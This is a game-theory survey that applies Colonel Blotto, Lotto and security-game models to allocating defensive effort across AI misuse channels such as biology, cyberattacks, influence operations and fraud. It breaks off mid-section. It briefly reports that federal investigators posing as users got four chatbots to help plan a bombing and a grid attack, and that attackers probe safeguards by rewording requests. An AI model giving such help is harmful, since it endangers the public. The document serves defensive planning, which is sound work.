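# Colonel Blotto and Related Models for Dividing Defensive Effort Across AI Misuse Channels

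## Misuse channels, defensive effort and the game theory needed here

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, including through fraud, propaganda, computer intrusion and help with weapons. The companies that build AI systems and the governments that oversee them try to prevent misuse, but their resources are limited. A company has a limited number of analysts and engineers and limited computing power, and an analyst who spends an hour tracing scam accounts can't use that hour for other work. Attackers, meanwhile, can look for the misuse channel that gets the least attention.

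Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, has a long literature on this kind of problem. The French mathematician Émile Borel described the first version in 1921, in a game later named Colonel Blotto. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys the century of work since then. In one of its examples, a defender spreads computing power and security software over a collection of websites while an attacker tries to compromise as many as possible. No published paper appears to apply the Blotto game by name to AI misuse. There are no real AI figures to put into the existing formulas, so any worked example has to start from made-up numbers.

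A *channel* is one way of misusing AI to cause harm. Blotto papers call it a battlefield or a contest, and papers on security games call it a target. The *defender* is the company or government that spends effort on prevention, the *attacker* is whoever tries to misuse the AI, and a *breach* is an attempt that succeeds. *Effort* means staff time, computing power and money, treated as if they were interchangeable. An *allocation* is a way of dividing a limited budget of effort among the channels.

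### The channels

Misuse in biology could do very great harm, and the intent behind a request is often hard to judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 one of the company's classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to change how it spreads and evades immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Similar research can also help with making vaccines.

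Cyberattacks are already frequent. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in early December 2026 that it had responded to "numerous" incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

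In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian influence operation. The operatives had used ChatGPT, among other tools, to help run the Social Research Center, a fake research organisation in Latin America. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, local employees wrote much of the published material themselves and apparently had no idea whom they worked for.

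Fraud is the fourth channel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to run fake dating profiles and to pose as investment experts and police officers demanding fines. Judging by the scammers' messages, the network may have reached hundreds of people.

The boundaries between misuse channels are partly a matter of choice. Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas, which include surveillance and conventional weapons. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, groups scams with blackmail and sexual deepfakes, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The choice matters because the number of channels is an input to the models, so splitting fraud into romance scams and investment scams gives the defender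 one more front to cover.

Dividing defensive effort is a game because attackers move between fronts. OpenAI observes that organised criminal groups rarely keep to one type of scam and use whatever they think will work on the victim. An insurer can rank earthquakes and fires by likelihood and harm, because a weak building code does not make an earthquake more likely. A defender against people has to consider how the likelihoods will change once the defences are in place. Most criminals switch mainly within a channel, however, and a romance scammer who loses a ChatGPT account will not take up virology. A model with a single attacker who chooses freely among all channels therefore describes most criminals poorly, though it is reasonable for a well-funded state service.

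### Three kinds of effort

*Red-teaming* means testing a system by playing the attacker, to find weaknesses and repair them. Companies red-team their own models, and outsiders also look for weaknesses. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posed as ordinary users and tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four popular chatbots helped them plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid.

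*Safeguards* are technical measures that stop a model from helping with misuse. Some work inside the model, through training that teaches it to refuse, and others sit around it, like the classifier that caught the chikungunya request. Companies often use test results to decide where to add safeguards. In 2025 several companies released models with heightened safeguards because testing had not let them rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Companies now include rules for when to add safeguards in their published risk frameworks.

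*Monitoring* means watching the use of a deployed system to detect misuse, ban accounts and respond. In *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic says its team detects suspicious activity, investigates it, works out who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, and uses the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Because of that last step, monitoring now can improve the safeguards later, so a defender has to divide effort among kinds of work as well as among channels.

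### Incentives

Until about 2000, most people who worked on computer security treated it as a technical subject. The field that its founders named the economics of information security then grew from the observation that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. *The Economics of Information Security*, by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Moore, summarised this observation in *Science* in October 2006. Their best-known evidence came from banking. American banks generally bore the cost of card fraud, while British banks mostly got away with telling customers that the cash machines were secure and that anyone who complained must be mistaken or lying. The British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless. The economist Hal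 Varian had described a similar problem with antivirus software in 2000. A computer owner might well pay $20 to save a hard disk, but would hardly pay it to stop a virus from using the machine to attack Microsoft's website. Anderson and Moore concluded that game theory and microeconomics were becoming as important to security engineers as the mathematics of cryptography.

The same concern applies to AI. When a scam ring writes its messages with ChatGPT, the victims lose the money, not OpenAI, though OpenAI may face lawsuits or damage to its reputation. A company with excellent technical staff can therefore still spend less on defending a channel than the public would want, or divide its spending differently across channels.

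### A guessing game with two channels

Suppose a defender has one team, which can guard only one of two channels, X or Y, each day. The attacker cannot see where the team is and picks one channel to attack. If the team is there, the attack fails and neither side gains or loses anything. Otherwise, the attack succeeds, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1. These gains and losses are the *payoffs*. The table gives the defender's payoffs; the attacker's are the same with the sign reversed.

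| | Attacker picks X | Attacker picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards X | 0 | −1 |
| Defender guards Y | −1 | 0 |

Each side's gain here is the other's loss, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. Paarporn and Marden instead define the Blotto game so that the two payoffs always add up to the total value of the contests. The difference doesn't matter, because subtracting a fixed amount from one side's payoff changes neither side's best move.

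A *pure strategy* is a definite choice, such as "guard X". A defender who always guards X loses every time, because the attacker notices and goes to Y. Alternating daily between the two works only until the attacker sees the pattern. No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the attacker goes to Y, the defender wants to move the team there, but then the attacker prefers X, and the cycle repeats.

A player using a *mixed strategy* picks an option at random, with chosen probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the team guards X. An attack on X then succeeds with probability 1 − *p* and an attack on Y with probability *p*. An attacker who has worked out *p* will choose the channel with the higher chance of success, so the defender wants to make that higher chance as low as possible. It is lowest at *p* = 1/2, where an attack on either channel succeeds half the time. The attacker also does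 best to pick each channel half the time, because a defender who knew the attacker favoured one channel would guard it.

These two strategies form an *equilibrium*: neither side gains by changing its own alone. Randomising has cut the defender's average loss from 1 to 1/2, and with one team for two channels no plan can do better. By a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann, every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game of this kind gives the same average payoff, *V*, and one can reach it from either side:

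$$V = \max_{D}\,\min_{A}\,U(D,A) = \min_{A}\,\max_{D}\,U(D,A)$$

Here *D* and *A* are the mixed strategies of the defender and attacker, and *U* is the defender's average payoff. The first expression is the most the defender can secure when the attacker knows *D* and chooses the most damaging reply. The second is what the defender gets when the attacker has to commit first. Since the two are equal, the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least this payoff, even if the attacker knows the strategy. In the guessing game, the defender can announce in advance that it will toss a coin and still lose only 1/2 on average, as long as the result stays secret.

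Randomizing makes more sense for movable effort, such as which accounts get a manual audit this week or which channel the red team tests next, than for whether to have biological safeguards at all, which no company would leave to chance.

### Three channels: A, B and C

A slightly larger example makes it possible to compare the models. There are three channels, A, B and C, and a breach causes 10 units of harm in A, 6 in B and 4 in C. The channels and numbers are illustrative. A defender who protects A perfectly and neglects B and C has protected half of the 20 units at stake. The values represent harm to the public. A company that counted only its own losses might assign different values, so the incentive problem arises here too.

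Leave C aside for a moment and play the guessing game with A and B. If the team always guards A, the attacker goes to B and the defender loses 6 each time. If the team splits its days evenly, the attacker goes to A and the average loss is 10 × 1/2 = 5. The best plan makes the two channels equally attractive:

10(1 − *p*) = 6*p*, so *p* = 10/16 = 5/8.

The team guards A five days in eight, and the average loss falls to 3.75 whichever channel the attacker picks. Let *q* be the probability of an attack on A. A defender who guards A loses 6(1 − *q*) on average, and one who guards B loses 10*q*. In equilibrium these are equal, so *q* = 3/8. The attacker chooses B, the less harmful channel, five times in eight because the team is more often at A. An analyst who saw only the record of attacks might conclude that B was the greater danger and move the team there, which would let the attacker do more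 harm by switching to A.

When C is added back, the plan that was best for two channels leaves it undefended. An attacker who goes there collects 4 every time, which is more than 3.75, so the team has to spend at least a little time on C.

### What the models disagree about

All this rests on assumptions that suit a guessing game. The models that follow it change them, and they differ on four questions.

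1. What wins a channel? In the Blotto game the larger amount of effort wins outright, so 5 units of defence in A beat 4 units of attack for certain. Other models work with odds. In the simplest of them each side's chance equals its share of the effort, and the same attack gets through four times in nine. The rule decides whether it pays to spread effort thinly. Half a team on each channel does as well as the coin toss if half a team stops half the attacks. If the attacker only has to outnumber it, half a team may stop nothing.

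2. How do breaches add up? The obvious way is to sum them, so that losing A and C costs 14. In a *weakest-link* situation one breach anywhere defeats the whole defence, and losing C alone costs the full 20. A defender who writes off C to protect A is making a reasonable sacrifice in the first case and a ruinous one in the second.

3. Who moves first? The two sides of a Blotto game choose at the same time. In a *security game* the defender commits to a plan, possibly a random one, and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. Von Neumann's theorem means that in a zero-sum game the order makes no difference as long as the attacker sees only the probabilities. It does make a difference if the attacker can see where the team actually is, or if the two sides value the channels differently.

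4. What does each side know? The basic models assume that both sides know the budgets and the harm values. Real defenders know much less. OpenAI could not establish the full losses from the Cambodian operation even after investigating it, so the harm of a breach can be uncertain after the fact as well as before. Attackers start out ignorant too, but they can learn by trying, and Anthropic describes persistent groups that test its safeguards continuously.

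## The Colonel Blotto game and its solutions

In the guessing game the defender had one team that could not split up. In the Colonel Blotto game each side has a budget of effort and can divide it as finely as it likes. The defender has *X* units and the attacker has *Y*. There are *n* channels, channel *c* has a value *v<sub>c</sub>*, and the values add up to a total *φ*. Both sides divide their budgets at the same moment, so neither sees the other's choice, and whoever puts more effort into a channel wins it. Paarporn and Marden give ties to the defender, a convention that seldom matters. If the defender's allocation is *x* and the attacker's is *y*, the defender's payoff is

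$$u(x,y)=\sum_{c=1}^{n} v_c\,\mathbb{1}(x_c \ge y_c)$$

where the last term equals 1 if the defender's amount in channel *c* at least matches the attacker's, and 0 if it does not. The attacker gets the rest of *φ*. In the three-channel example the values are 10, 6 and 4, so *φ* is 20. Suppose from here on that the defender has 60 units of effort and the attacker has 100.

### Why a fixed allocation fails

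If the defender always puts 30 units into A, 18 into B and 12 into C, an attacker who knows this can spend 31, 19 and 13, take all three channels and have 37 units left over. Every other fixed split of 60 units fails too, because the attacker's 100 units are enough to outspend the defender in every channel. Equal budgets don't solve the problem. A defender with 100 units who always splits them 50, 30 and 20 loses 16 of the 20 units of value to an attacker who ignores C and puts 60 into A and 40 into B.

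A fixed allocation protects every channel only if the defender can match the attacker's whole budget on all of them at once, which here would take 300 units. A fixed allocation also leaves the attacker exposed. If it always spends 50, 30 and 20, a defender with 60 units can match it on A and keep half the total value.

At the other extreme, one side may be too weak for any plan to help. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, note that a side with more than *n* times its rival's budget can outbid it on all *n* channels. If an attacker has 100 units and there are three channels, a defender with fewer than about 33 units loses all three. Between these extremes, at least one side has to randomise, and the mathematical problem is to find the right probabilities.

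### From Borel to Roberson

Borel's 1921 paper dealt with equal budgets and three channels of equal value. Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, in *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, date the solution to 1938, when Borel published it with Jean Ville. Suppose each side has 90 units. In the solution, each side's amount in a channel is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. An opponent who puts 30 units into a channel then wins it half the time, and one who puts in 45 wins it three times in four. Each unit adds the same chance of winning wherever it goes, up to 60 in a channel, so no split wins the opponent more than one and a half of the three channels on average.

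The three amounts must also add up to exactly 90 every time, which three independent draws would not guarantee. Borel and Ville solve this by starting with an equilateral triangle 90 units high and placing a hemisphere on the circle inside it that touches all three sides. They pick a point at random on the hemisphere's surface, drop it straight down onto the triangle, and use its distances to the three sides as the amounts. These distances always add up to the triangle's height, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60.

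Gross and Wagner named the game in a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force. They extended Borel's result to any number of equal channels, still with equal budgets, and solved the game with unequal budgets for two channels. The two-channel game is much easier to solve because the amount a side puts in one channel fixes the amount in the other. If a defender with 60 units faces an attacker with 100 over two equal channels, the defender can put everything on one channel, chosen by a coin toss. The attacker would need more than 120 units to beat 60 on both, so it has to guess which channel is defended, as in the guessing game. The defender wins one channel half the time and so keeps a quarter of the total value on average.

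The first solution for unequal budgets on three or more channels came in 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved the case where all channels have equal value. Roberson's *The Colonel Blotto game* splits the problem in two. He first worked out the probability distribution of how much each side should put into a single channel, then looked for a way to link these distributions so that each side's allocations always add up to its budget.

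The tying together works if the weaker budget is more than 2/*n* of the stronger one. In that case the weaker side keeps a share *X*/(2*Y*) of the value. Below that point the ideal plan for a single channel would sometimes use more than the weaker side's entire budget. With three equal channels and 60 units against 100, for instance, it would sometimes put up to 66.7 units into one channel, and the defender has only 60. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, corrected two details of the original theorems and gave the weaker side's share in this range, where the budget ratio *X*/*Y* lies between 1/(*n* − 1) and 2/*n*:

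$$\frac{2}{n}-\frac{2Y}{n^2X}$$

For three equal channels this comes to 29.6%. The number of channels therefore matters when there are few of them, and soon stops mattering:

| Number of equal channels | Share kept by a defender with 60 units against 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 29.6% |
| 4 or more | 30% |

### The General Lotto game

A hard budget is even more difficult to handle when channels are unequal, and most later work avoids it. In the *General Lotto game*, each side has to meet its budget only on average, so it can spend more on some days if it spends less on others. *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (Hart, 2008) introduced a version with whole units of effort and used it to find optimal strategies for every whole-unit Blotto game with equal budgets. According to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024), a Lotto solution gives a Blotto solution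 whenever its distributions for the separate channels can be combined into a single plan that meets the budget exactly.

For divisible effort the result fits on two lines. In equilibrium the defender keeps this share of the total value:

$$L(X,Y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{X}{2Y} & \text{if } X<Y\\[2ex] 1-\dfrac{Y}{2X} & \text{if } X\ge Y\end{cases}$$

With 60 units against 100, the defender keeps 60/200, or 30%, of the 20 units of value. That is 6 units, so the expected harm is 14.

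The formula doesn't include the number of channels or their separate values because of how the attacker plays. On each channel, the attacker draws an amount uniformly between 0 and a cap of 2*Y* times that channel's share of the total value. In the example the caps are 100, 60 and 40. A unit of defence in A raises the chance of holding A by 1/100, and A is worth 10, so the unit saves 0.1 on average. The caps are proportional to the channels' values, so a unit also saves 0.1 in B (6/60) and in C (4/40). The defender therefore can't save more than 6 on average, however it divides its 60 units.

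The defender's strategy guarantees it the 6. On each channel it allocates nothing with probability 0.4, which is 1 − *X*/*Y*, and otherwise draws an amount uniformly up to the same cap. A token attack on a channel then succeeds four times in ten, so token attacks on all three channels give the attacker 8 on average. Each unit of attack adds 0.06 on any channel, so 100 units add another 6, and the attacker gets no more than 14.

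| Channel | Harm if breached | Cap for both sides | Defender's average | Attacker's average | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 30 | 50 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 60 | 18 | 30 | 4.2 |
| C | 4 | 40 | 12 | 20 | 2.8 |

On average, both sides spend on each channel in proportion to its value. The record of attacks would therefore be a fair guide to how the channels rank in danger, unlike in the guessing game, where the attacker more often chose the less harmful channel.

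The defender abandons channels at random because its 60 units are too few to compete everywhere. If it defended every channel every day, its averages of 30, 18 and 12 would face an attacker averaging 50, 30 and 20. By skipping each channel four days in ten, it can match the attacker's averages on the days it does defend. It then holds each channel on half of those days, or 30% of all days. The absences must be random because an attacker who could predict them would take the undefended channels with little effort and save the rest for other days. When the defender has the larger budget, the attacker skips channels instead.

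The formula also shows how much a larger budget buys against 100 units of attack:

| Defender's budget | Share kept | Harm prevented, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 3 |
| 60 | 30% | 6 |
| 100 | 50% | 10 |
| 200 | 75% | 15 |
| 500 | 90% | 18 |

Each unit prevents the same amount of harm up to parity and less after that. The last 300 units in the table prevent less harm than the first 60.

### How closely the two games agree

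According to Paarporn and Marden, each side gets half the value in both the Blotto and Lotto games when budgets are equal. When budgets are unequal but channels are equal, the two games agree if the weaker budget is at least 2/*n* of the stronger. Below that, the Lotto game gives the weaker side more than Blotto does, because the weaker side benefits more from saving up. Paarporn and Marden judge the Lotto figure an accurate approximation with about ten or more channels. It can be badly wrong with few channels and very unequal budgets. For example, a defender with 300 units against an attacker's 100 on three channels can guarantee holding all three under a hard budget. The Lotto formula gives the defender only 83% of the value, because a Lotto attacker can save up for a day when it spends more than 300.

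In the example with channels A, B and C, the attacker can follow its Lotto strategy without exceeding its budget. It picks a number between 0 and 100 at random, puts that many units into A, and splits the rest between B and C in the ratio 60 to 40. The defender can't do the same, because its strategy sometimes calls for up to 100 units in A and it has only 60. So under a hard budget, the defender keeps at most 30%, and possibly a little less.

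Schwartz and colleagues found that the formula is exact for channels of unequal value if there are enough channels of each value. The required number is never below three, and it is four when the defender has 60 units against the attacker's 100. If A, B and C each consisted of four equal parts, the defender would therefore keep exactly 30% under a hard budget. In the Lotto game, redrawing the boundaries to split fraud into two channels does not leave the defender worse off, provided that the parts are together worth as much as the original channel and the attacker has no more effort than before. This result assumes that the total loss is the sum of the losses in each channel, so it fails when one breach anywhere defeats the whole defence.

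In their proof, the defender also gives each group of equally valued channels a fixed sum in proportion to the group's total value, here 30, 18 and 12, and randomises only how that sum is split within the group. An organisation could therefore set a fixed annual budget for each kind of misuse and still play an optimal strategy.

### Channels that matter differently to each side

In the models so far, the attacker wants exactly the harm that the defender fears, but a fraud ring wants money and may have little use for a channel that could kill many people. Kovenock and Roberson solved the Lotto game for sides that value the channels differently. They treat each channel as an *all-pay auction*, in which both bidders pay their bids and only the higher bidder wins the prize. A side's incentive to compete for a channel is the channel's value to that side divided by what one more unit of budget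 would be worth to it. The side with the stronger incentive always puts effort into the channel, and the other side sometimes puts in none.

Suppose the attacker values A at 4, B at 6 and C at 10, while the defender's values stay at 10, 6 and 4. Under their equations, with the same budgets, the attacker still averages 50, 30 and 20 units, as if it shared the defender's values. The defender moves to about 46, 11 and 3, guarding A 92% of the time and C only 15% of the time. It still loses 14 on average. The attacker now takes 82% of the total value by its own measure, up from 70%, because it wins C almost every time. On these numbers, a company whose opponents mostly want money would do well to guard the channel those opponents value most only thinly and concentrate on the one the public fears most.

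The numbers are an illustration, and other values can complicate the results. When the two sides value channels differently, their payoffs no longer add up to a constant, and von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply. Kovenock and Roberson found ranges of budgets and values with several equilibria that have different payoffs. In those ranges the theory gives no single forecast, so a planner would have to know which equilibrium the players are in. Kovenock and Roberson also showed that a difference in values alone can make the Blotto and Lotto games give different results, even when the budgets are equal.

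### Effort that costs something

In the classic game, unspent effort is worthless, so both sides spend everything. In practice, analysts could use unspent effort to improve the product, and a scammer could use it on another victim. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) lets each side keep the value of whatever it does not spend. The paper assumes equal channels, and which side holds back then depends on the stakes.

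In an example with three equal channels, the defender has the usual 60 units of effort and the attacker has 100, and the total prize is measured in the same units. If the prize is worth 100 units, each side commits only 50, and on average neither gains anything from the contest. If it is worth 200, the defender commits all 60 and the attacker only about 77. The defender then keeps 39% of the channels, compared with 29.6% when the attacker has no other use for its effort. Once the prize passes 270 units, both sides commit their whole budgets, as in the classic game. The defender therefore gains when the attacker has attractive alternative uses for its effort. The model leaves out the possibility that a unit of effort costs the two sides very different amounts, which matters a great deal for AI misuse.

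In *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, Kaźmierowski (2025) studied games in which effort comes in whole units, and allowed separate costs for acquiring units and for assigning them to each channel. He showed that any such game is equivalent to a zero-sum Blotto game with one extra battlefield. Adding each side's costs to the other side's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's best move, since neither player can affect the other's costs. An ordinary computer program can then solve the game in a time that grows manageably with the budgets and the number of channels.

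In one of his small examples, each side has two units, there are two channels, and each unit used costs 1. Using no units is an equilibrium strategy, and so is putting one unit in each channel. A player who switches between these strategies gets the same payoff, but the opponent's payoff changes. A defender that considers only its own payoff could therefore be indifferent between a full defence and none.

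### Games inside the channels

The rule that the larger amount wins is crude. Ten analysts don't necessarily beat nine scammers, because the outcome depends on which accounts the analysts look at and which tricks the scammers try. In *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025), the players first divide their soldiers without seeing each other's choices. They then play a separate zero-sum game on every battlefield, with payoffs that depend on how many soldiers each side sent there.

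They also compared two ways of scoring the whole contest, by the sum of the results and by the defender's worst result. A small example shows the difference. Let each of channels A, B and C have four entry points, and let the attacker try one entry point in each channel. A defender with *k* teams in a channel guards *k* of its entry points at random and stops the attempt with probability *k*/4. With four teams in all, a defender who cares about the sum puts all four into A, where each team prevents 2.5 units of expected harm, compared with 1.5 in B and 1 in C. A defender who cares about the worst channel splits them roughly 2.5, 1.4 and 0.1 on average, which limits the expected harm in each channel to about 3.9. The total expected harm is higher, at 11.6 compared with 10, but every channel gets some protection.

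Afiouni and colleagues studied when such games have an equilibrium. With whole soldiers and a score that sums the results, an equilibrium always exists and a computer can find one efficiently. Under the worst-result score, an equilibrium may not exist if both sides allocate soldiers. If only the defender allocates soldiers and the attacker chooses where and how to strike, one does exist and can be found efficiently. With divisible soldiers, an equilibrium may not exist even when results are summed, unless only the defender allocates and each battlefield's payoff rises linearly with the number of defenders, as in the case with four entry points. Games in which only the defender allocates soldiers are closely related to security games, in which the attacker also sees the defender's plan before choosing.

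### An application to scams

Chia and Chuang (2011) used a Blotto game to study phishing, which is fraud by deceptive messages. Benkő, Parti and Biczók (2026), in *Cybercrime and Prevention*, applied the idea to social engineering, the manipulation of people into handing over money or access. They built one model for countries and one for organisations. The channels they study overlap with those of AI misuse, since language models now write convincing scam messages.

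The country model has five channels: technical-support scams, callers who pose as relatives, messages that impersonate official bodies, investment scams and romance fraud. The size of each channel comes from a 2022 survey of 4,200 people in the United States, Hungary and Finland. The defender gets 5, 10 or 15 troops, depending on national cybersecurity spending. The attacker's number of troops depends on how attractive the country looks to criminals, which the researchers scored from income, internet use, number of social media users, main language and a cybersecurity index.

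| Country | Defender's troops | Attacker's troops | Best allocation's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 5 | 12 | 12% |
| Finland | 15 | 11 | 74% |
| United States | 15 | 16 | 25% |

In Hungary, impersonation of official bodies is such a large channel that the defender will almost certainly lose it, so the best plans protect the smaller ones. The best American plan likewise leaves the largest channel almost undefended. Benkő and colleagues estimate that spending about €27 million more a year would move Hungary up a category and double its troops.

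These percentages come from a program that listed every possible allocation for each side and counted how many of the attacker's allocations each defensive plan beats, so they are not equilibrium results. The researchers chose this method because a national awareness campaign runs for months or years, so a government has to commit to one allocation. But the method counts weak attacks as heavily as strong ones, and criminals have the whole campaign to find a strong one. Finland's 74% is its chance of beating an opponent who chooses at random, and its chance against one who has watched the campaign is probably lower.

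The model for organisations looks for an equilibrium. It has eight channels, including physical access, supply chains and the manipulation of key operators, each with its own size and value. The researchers described five organisations from public information and disguised their names. For each one, the program sampled many allocations and used *regret matching*, a procedure that repeatedly shifts probability towards the choices that would have done better in the past.

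An international insurer with 20 troops against 19 led on six of the eight channels. A family wood-processing firm with 5 against 10 was behind on almost every channel. Its only advantage, a slight one, was in protecting the plant manager, and an attacker who deceived the manager could halt the factory. Under the simple Lotto formula, which uses only the troop numbers, the insurer would keep 52.5% of the value and the wood firm 25%. Much of the result therefore comes from the ratio of troops, and the troop numbers come from scoring tables that the researchers drew up themselves.

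Benkő and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all attackers as one player, that regret matching only approximates an equilibrium, and that practical limits on randomising may restrict the model's use. The country comparison supports the general point that a weaker defender should concentrate on some battlefields instead of defending them all, but it doesn't establish how much Hungary should spend.

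### What a company could randomise

In the Lotto solution, a weak defender leaves its most valuable channel empty 40% of the time. No company could run its biological safeguards that way, and the theory does not require it. Paarporn and Marden describe a version of the game in which one side has effort in place on a channel before the contest starts. The defender wins channel *c* if *x<sub>c</sub>* + *p<sub>c</sub>* ≥ *y<sub>c</sub>*, where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the effort in place. Permanent safeguards such as refusal training and classifiers belong in *p<sub>c</sub>*. The random draw applies to *x<sub>c</sub>*, the effort that managers can move from week to week, so when *x<sub>c</sub>* is zero, the channel has only its permanent protection.

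Rotating audits are the clearest example of randomized allocation. Suppose a team that looks for influence operations has enough analysts to search closely in three languages out of ten. If it always searches the three that produced the most cases last year, operators in the other seven face little risk of a close search. If it draws three at random each week, with higher odds for the more important languages, every operator faces some chance of being searched. The team should redraw often enough that attackers can't learn the current assignment and exploit it, but an analyst who needs a month to learn a new channel can't rotate weekly.

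Unannounced test campaigns work in a similar way. A red team can choose the channel and date of its next exercise at random, without telling the staff who run the monitoring. Because the company's own staff can't prepare specially for the test, the results better reflect how the monitoring performs in an ordinary week.

Some effort can't move at all, since a company can't hire a virologist for a random fortnight. Randomising also makes little sense where a single loss would be intolerable, because the Blotto payoff is an average, so one breach with a loss of 10 units counts the same as ten breaches with a loss of 1 each. A fraud team can accept this because it loses some cases every day and can make up for them. A good average would not make up for a pathogen that escaped notice in a week when the random draw had sent the biologists elsewhere.

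## Security games, where the attacker sees the defence first

In a security game, the attacker studies the defender's plan and then strikes one target, whereas in Colonel Blotto both sides divide their budgets across the channels at the same time. Game theorists call a game with this order of moves a *Stackelberg game*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who wrote about such games in 1934.

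The assumption that the attacker sees the defence first fits airports. Milind Tambe, a computer scientist whose group applied security games to policing, explained in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that anyone can see where and when the police set up checkpoints, so an attacker can react to them. Attackers can study AI safeguards too. Companies publish their rules for adding safeguards, and an attacker can send a model the same request in many wordings and note which ones it refuses. Monitoring is harder to observe, because a user who loses an account learns little about what caused the ban or how many analysts were looking.

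If the defence plan is random, security games usually assume that the attacker learns only its probabilities. For instance, the attacker might know that a team spends two days in three on fraud, but not whether it is working on fraud today.

### Coverage and the four payoffs

The *coverage* of a channel is the probability that the defender stops an attack on it. In the simplest security game, a team stops every attack on the channel it is guarding, so a second team on the same channel adds nothing. If one team guards channel A on 50% of days, B on 30% and C on 20%, their coverage is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which adds up to 1, the number of teams.

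Each channel has four payoffs, one for each side when the defender covers it and one for each side when the defender does not. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, give this example for one target:

| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

If coverage is *c*, the attacker's expected payoff is 30(1 − *c*) − 10*c*, or 30 − 40*c*, so an attack is worthwhile only if coverage is below three-quarters. The −10 is what a caught attacker loses, such as their freedom or, for a scammer, a stock of working accounts.

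The payoffs are assumed to depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether the defender is covering it, so a coverage plan needs only the probability that each target is covered. With ten teams and 100 targets, that means 100 numbers, although there are about 17 trillion ways to place the teams. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) used this shortcut to solve games that were too large for earlier methods.

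### Solving the game channel by channel

In the example with channels A, B and C, the defender loses 10, 6 or 4 from a breach and the attacker gains the same amount, while a stopped attack leaves both at zero. If a breach of channel *i* is worth *v<sub>i</sub>* to the attacker and the channel is covered with probability *c<sub>i</sub>*, an attack on it is worth *v<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *c<sub>i</sub>*) on average. The attacker picks the channel where this is highest. Suppose the defender has one team, enough to cover one channel fully. The defender finds the best allocation by repeatedly adding coverage to whichever channel the attacker would choose next.

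1. With no coverage anywhere, the attacker strikes A and gains 10. The defender raises A's coverage to 0.4, which brings the value of an attack there down to 6, the same as for B.
2. More coverage for A alone would only send the attacker to B, so the defender raises both and keeps them equally attractive. When A has 0.6 and B has 0.33, an attack on either is worth 4, the same as for C. This has used 0.93 of the team's time.
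3. The defender spreads the last 0.07 over all three channels in the same way.

The resulting coverage is 0.61 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.03 for C, and the expected loss is 3.87 whichever channel the attacker chooses. In a 31-day month, the team would spend 19 days on A, 11 on B and one on C, in an order the attacker can't predict.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give the general formula. Let *U<sup>u</sup><sub>i</sub>* and *U<sup>c</sup><sub>i</sub>* be the attacker's payoffs from striking target *i* when it is uncovered and covered, and let *E* be the attacker's expected payoff in equilibrium. Then

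$$c_i=\frac{U^u_i-E}{U^u_i-U^c_i}$$

for every target where *U<sup>u</sup><sub>i</sub>* is at least *E*, and zero for the rest. In the example this reduces to *c<sub>i</sub>* = 1 − *E*/*v<sub>i</sub>*, and the three coverages add up to 1 when *E* is 3.87. The formula is published, but the values for A, B and C are invented.

| Plan | Coverage of A, B, C | Attacker strikes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
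| One team, optimal | 0.61, 0.35, 0.03 | any channel | 3.87 |
| One team, in proportion to value | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | A | 5 |
| One team, only A | 1, 0, 0 | B | 6 |
| Half a team, optimal | 0.44, 0.06, 0 | A or B | 5.63 |

Spending in proportion to value is wrong here, although it was right in the Lotto game, where the attacker also spread its effort. Here the attacker can put everything into the channel where the remaining value is highest.

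With half a team, the defender does best to leave C undefended. An attacker can gain 4 from C but 5.63 from A or B, so time spent defending C would be wasted. C becomes worth covering only once the defender has more than 0.93 of a team.

If a team stops only 80% of the attacks on the channel it guards, the best plan for one full team again gives C nothing, and the loss rises from 3.87 to 4.5.

### Whose values count

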